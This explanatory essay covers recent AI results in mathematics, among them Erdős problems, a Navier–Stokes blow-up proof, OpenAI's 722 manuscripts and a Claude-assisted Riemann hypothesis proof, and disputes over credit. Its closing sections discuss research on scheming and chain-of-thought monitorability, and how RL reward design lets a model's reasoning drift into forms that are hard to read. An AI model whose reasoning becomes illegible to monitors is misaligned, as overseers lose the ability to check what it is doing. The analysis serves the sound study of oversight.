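The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and AI companies have often used them to advertise their models. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had only found solutions that were already in the literature. Later results were more substantial. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a famous question from 1946.

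Announcements like these don't reveal how many problems a model tried and failed to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered interesting and difficult enough for a solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt, with up to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

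A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more:

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
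| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different total. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has the same property, but its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in a set of *n* numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction brought that fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough, so the answer is no.

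Search contributed to these results, since the extra attempts added three solutions that the first run had missed or that had cost too much to count. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the first run. But all five models had the same tools, so the search program doesn't explain why only Astra succeeded. Two successes to none is a small difference, but luck is an unlikely explanation because Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at problems 74 and 126. Something in its training probably mattered, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough to tell how much of that was RL.

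The models are also unlikely to have copied their solutions. Nobody had published any, and Bloom's first inspection suggests that there are three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The models could well have combined known methods, though. The disproof of problem 74 is elementary, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solvable with a small change that people overlooked.

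Some combinations of known ideas are valuable. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution from before August 2026 that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. It is hard to deny that this added to human knowledge, even if every idea in the solution was already known.

### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal system had found a case where it can. In this case a smooth outside force acts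 on the fluid, which the official problem statement allows.

OpenAI has published more about the search than about the model. Nearly 100 agents first solved a question similar to Navier–Stokes, but for fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, with access to tools and a stored copy of the internet. It found the proof about 88 hours after the start. The work on Navier–Stokes used roughly 130 billion tokens, about two and a half times what R1-Zero would have generated during training if its attempts averaged 10,000 tokens.

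RL may have been important too. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, and during the search it switched the agents to a version that had been trained further. TechSpot points out that proofs suit RL because a program can check them. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training, so how much RL contributed is unknown.

The method came partly from human mathematicians. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, called forcing. Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working along similar lines for almost a year and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got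 no answer.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly. The dispute shows how hard it is to establish that a result goes beyond human data when the people closest to a solution are using the developer's products.

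GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean in another 17 hours. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought the proof could help the field after serious rewriting.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which no outside force pushes the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* noted that, according to their paper's repository, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that was still to come.

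### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of results. They include claimed proofs of famous conjectures in computer science and algebra. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. The model's actual success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out lesser results, or lower, because some proofs may be wrong.

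The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This suggests that most of these results needed far less search than Navier–Stokes, and that more of the ability was in the model itself. It is again impossible to tell whether that ability came from RL or from text. OpenAI also did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't judge how much mathematical guidance they contained.

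OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

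Many of the other manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October, and that OpenAI's release accounted for many of these. As of December, there appears to be no complete count of which manuscripts have survived independent review, so the evidence for each result depends mostly on whether it has a Lean proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

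### Seventeen million lines

The most famous of these results is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude and published the proof as a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

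The proof has passed unusually thorough checks. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified a day later that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

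These checks also affect one of OpenAI's October claims, that the same function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2, so the claim is now known to be true. OpenAI's own proof, given in a manuscript, could still contain a mistake.

Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he does not yet fully understand. The proof therefore includes steps that he could not have written alone at the time.

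It is too early to say how original those steps are. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems because solving one probably requires a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains either. Rubinstein's draft guide, already 265 pages long, lists the published results that the Lean code relies on. But the guide still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proof, so it can't yet show where the proof goes beyond known mathematics. Anthropic does not appear to have said what RL contributed to this version of Claude.

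A person may also have reached the result independently. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. If his proof is right, the Riemann hypothesis is a poor example of knowledge that was beyond people, although Claude's way of proving it may still be new. The Clay Institute had not decided by December whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

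The mathematical results largely confirm Silver and Sutton's prediction that AI would find theorems outside existing human data. They give weaker support to the explanation that experience made this possible. RL on checkable problems is the most likely reason for such rapid improvement. Showing this would require comparing each model with a version of it without RL, given the same tools and number of attempts, and the two companies with the strongest results have not published that comparison.

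### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Credit is even harder to assign outside mathematics. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen disputes the credit. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

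Both accounts could be partly true, because "helped" can mean anything from suggesting the central idea to analysing other people's data. A laboratory can test whether the enzymes work, but establishing who had the idea would require the full conversations and the group's earlier notes. If the important findings were already in what the group gave Claude, they were human data, supplied at the time of use instead of during training. Until that is settled, the enzyme system is weak evidence for discovery through experience.

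### Reasoning that drifts away from English

A language model can in principle carry out any algorithm by writing text and reading it back. Silver and Sutton suggest symbolic or continuous calculations as more efficient alternatives to human language. They add that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But it still writes its proofs in Lean, a language people designed.

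Heavy RL has made some models' reasoning strange. R1-Zero's switching between English and Chinese was an early case. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) includes reasoning from OpenAI's o3 in which words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" appear where their ordinary meanings make little sense. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote passages that were hard to follow and then gave a readable answer, though Claude models were an exception. The reasoning tended to get harder to read as the questions got harder.

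It is unclear whether the strange passages help. When Jose made a model continue from only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by about half, which suggests that the unreadable parts were useful. But removing passages from any argument leaves gaps, which could also lower accuracy. And when the model answered the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. Some of the strange text may therefore be a harmless habit rather than a more efficient way of thinking.

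Most reasoning also remains readable. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested how well a reader could detect particular behaviour from a model's reasoning, and found that RL at the scale then used for leading models did not make this much harder. Even the odd passages published from o3 consist of English words, mostly in English sentences, and are closer to a private jargon than to a new language. R1-Zero's "wait" is what a person might write on noticing a mistake, and Yue and colleagues found that an RL-trained model's solutions were still probable under its base model.

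Researchers have also tried to make models reason without words. Coconut, a 2024 method from Meta, feeds a network's internal numbers back into it instead of turning them into a token at each step. With the small model GPT-2, this worked better than written reasoning on a logic test that required planning, but worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The method doesn't show that a model can discover such reasoning for itself, because the researchers started training with written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with internal numbers.

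### Why rewards for the answer permit drift

In RLVR, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a clear solution and a barely readable one earn the same reward if their answers match. Because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, a stray word such as "overshadow" in a successful attempt becomes more probable whether or not it helped. This effect roughly cancels if the word is just as common in failed attempts, but the reward doesn't correct any drift that remains. It also favours odd shorthand if that helps the model reach an answer within its length limit.

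Developers can limit the drift with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the measure of disagreement between two models' probabilities. For any two texts *a* and *b* with rewards r(a) and r(b), the best possible model under this rule satisfies

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model. If both texts earn the same reward, the last factor is 1, and the model should prefer the readable one exactly as strongly as it did before training. This is why the penalty prevents drift that brings no benefit.

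A KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point in training, can't prevent drift that raises the success rate if the penalty's weight, β, is small. Suppose a model initially uses a readable style of reasoning 1,000 times as often as a garbled one, but the readable style succeeds 80% of the time and the garbled one 90%. With β at 0.1, the readable style remains about 370 times as common, but with β at 0.01, the garbled style becomes about 22 times as common as the readable one.

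For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 updates, so the model could move far from its starting point in many small steps. The DAPO recipe omits the penalty because long training is meant to change the model a great deal. A strong penalty would discourage useful new methods as well as strange wording, since it measures how improbable a text is under the reference model, not how hard it is to read.

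When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. The reasoning of released models is therefore readable partly because of what developers choose to reward, and its readability doesn't show that human language is the best medium for a model's reasoning.
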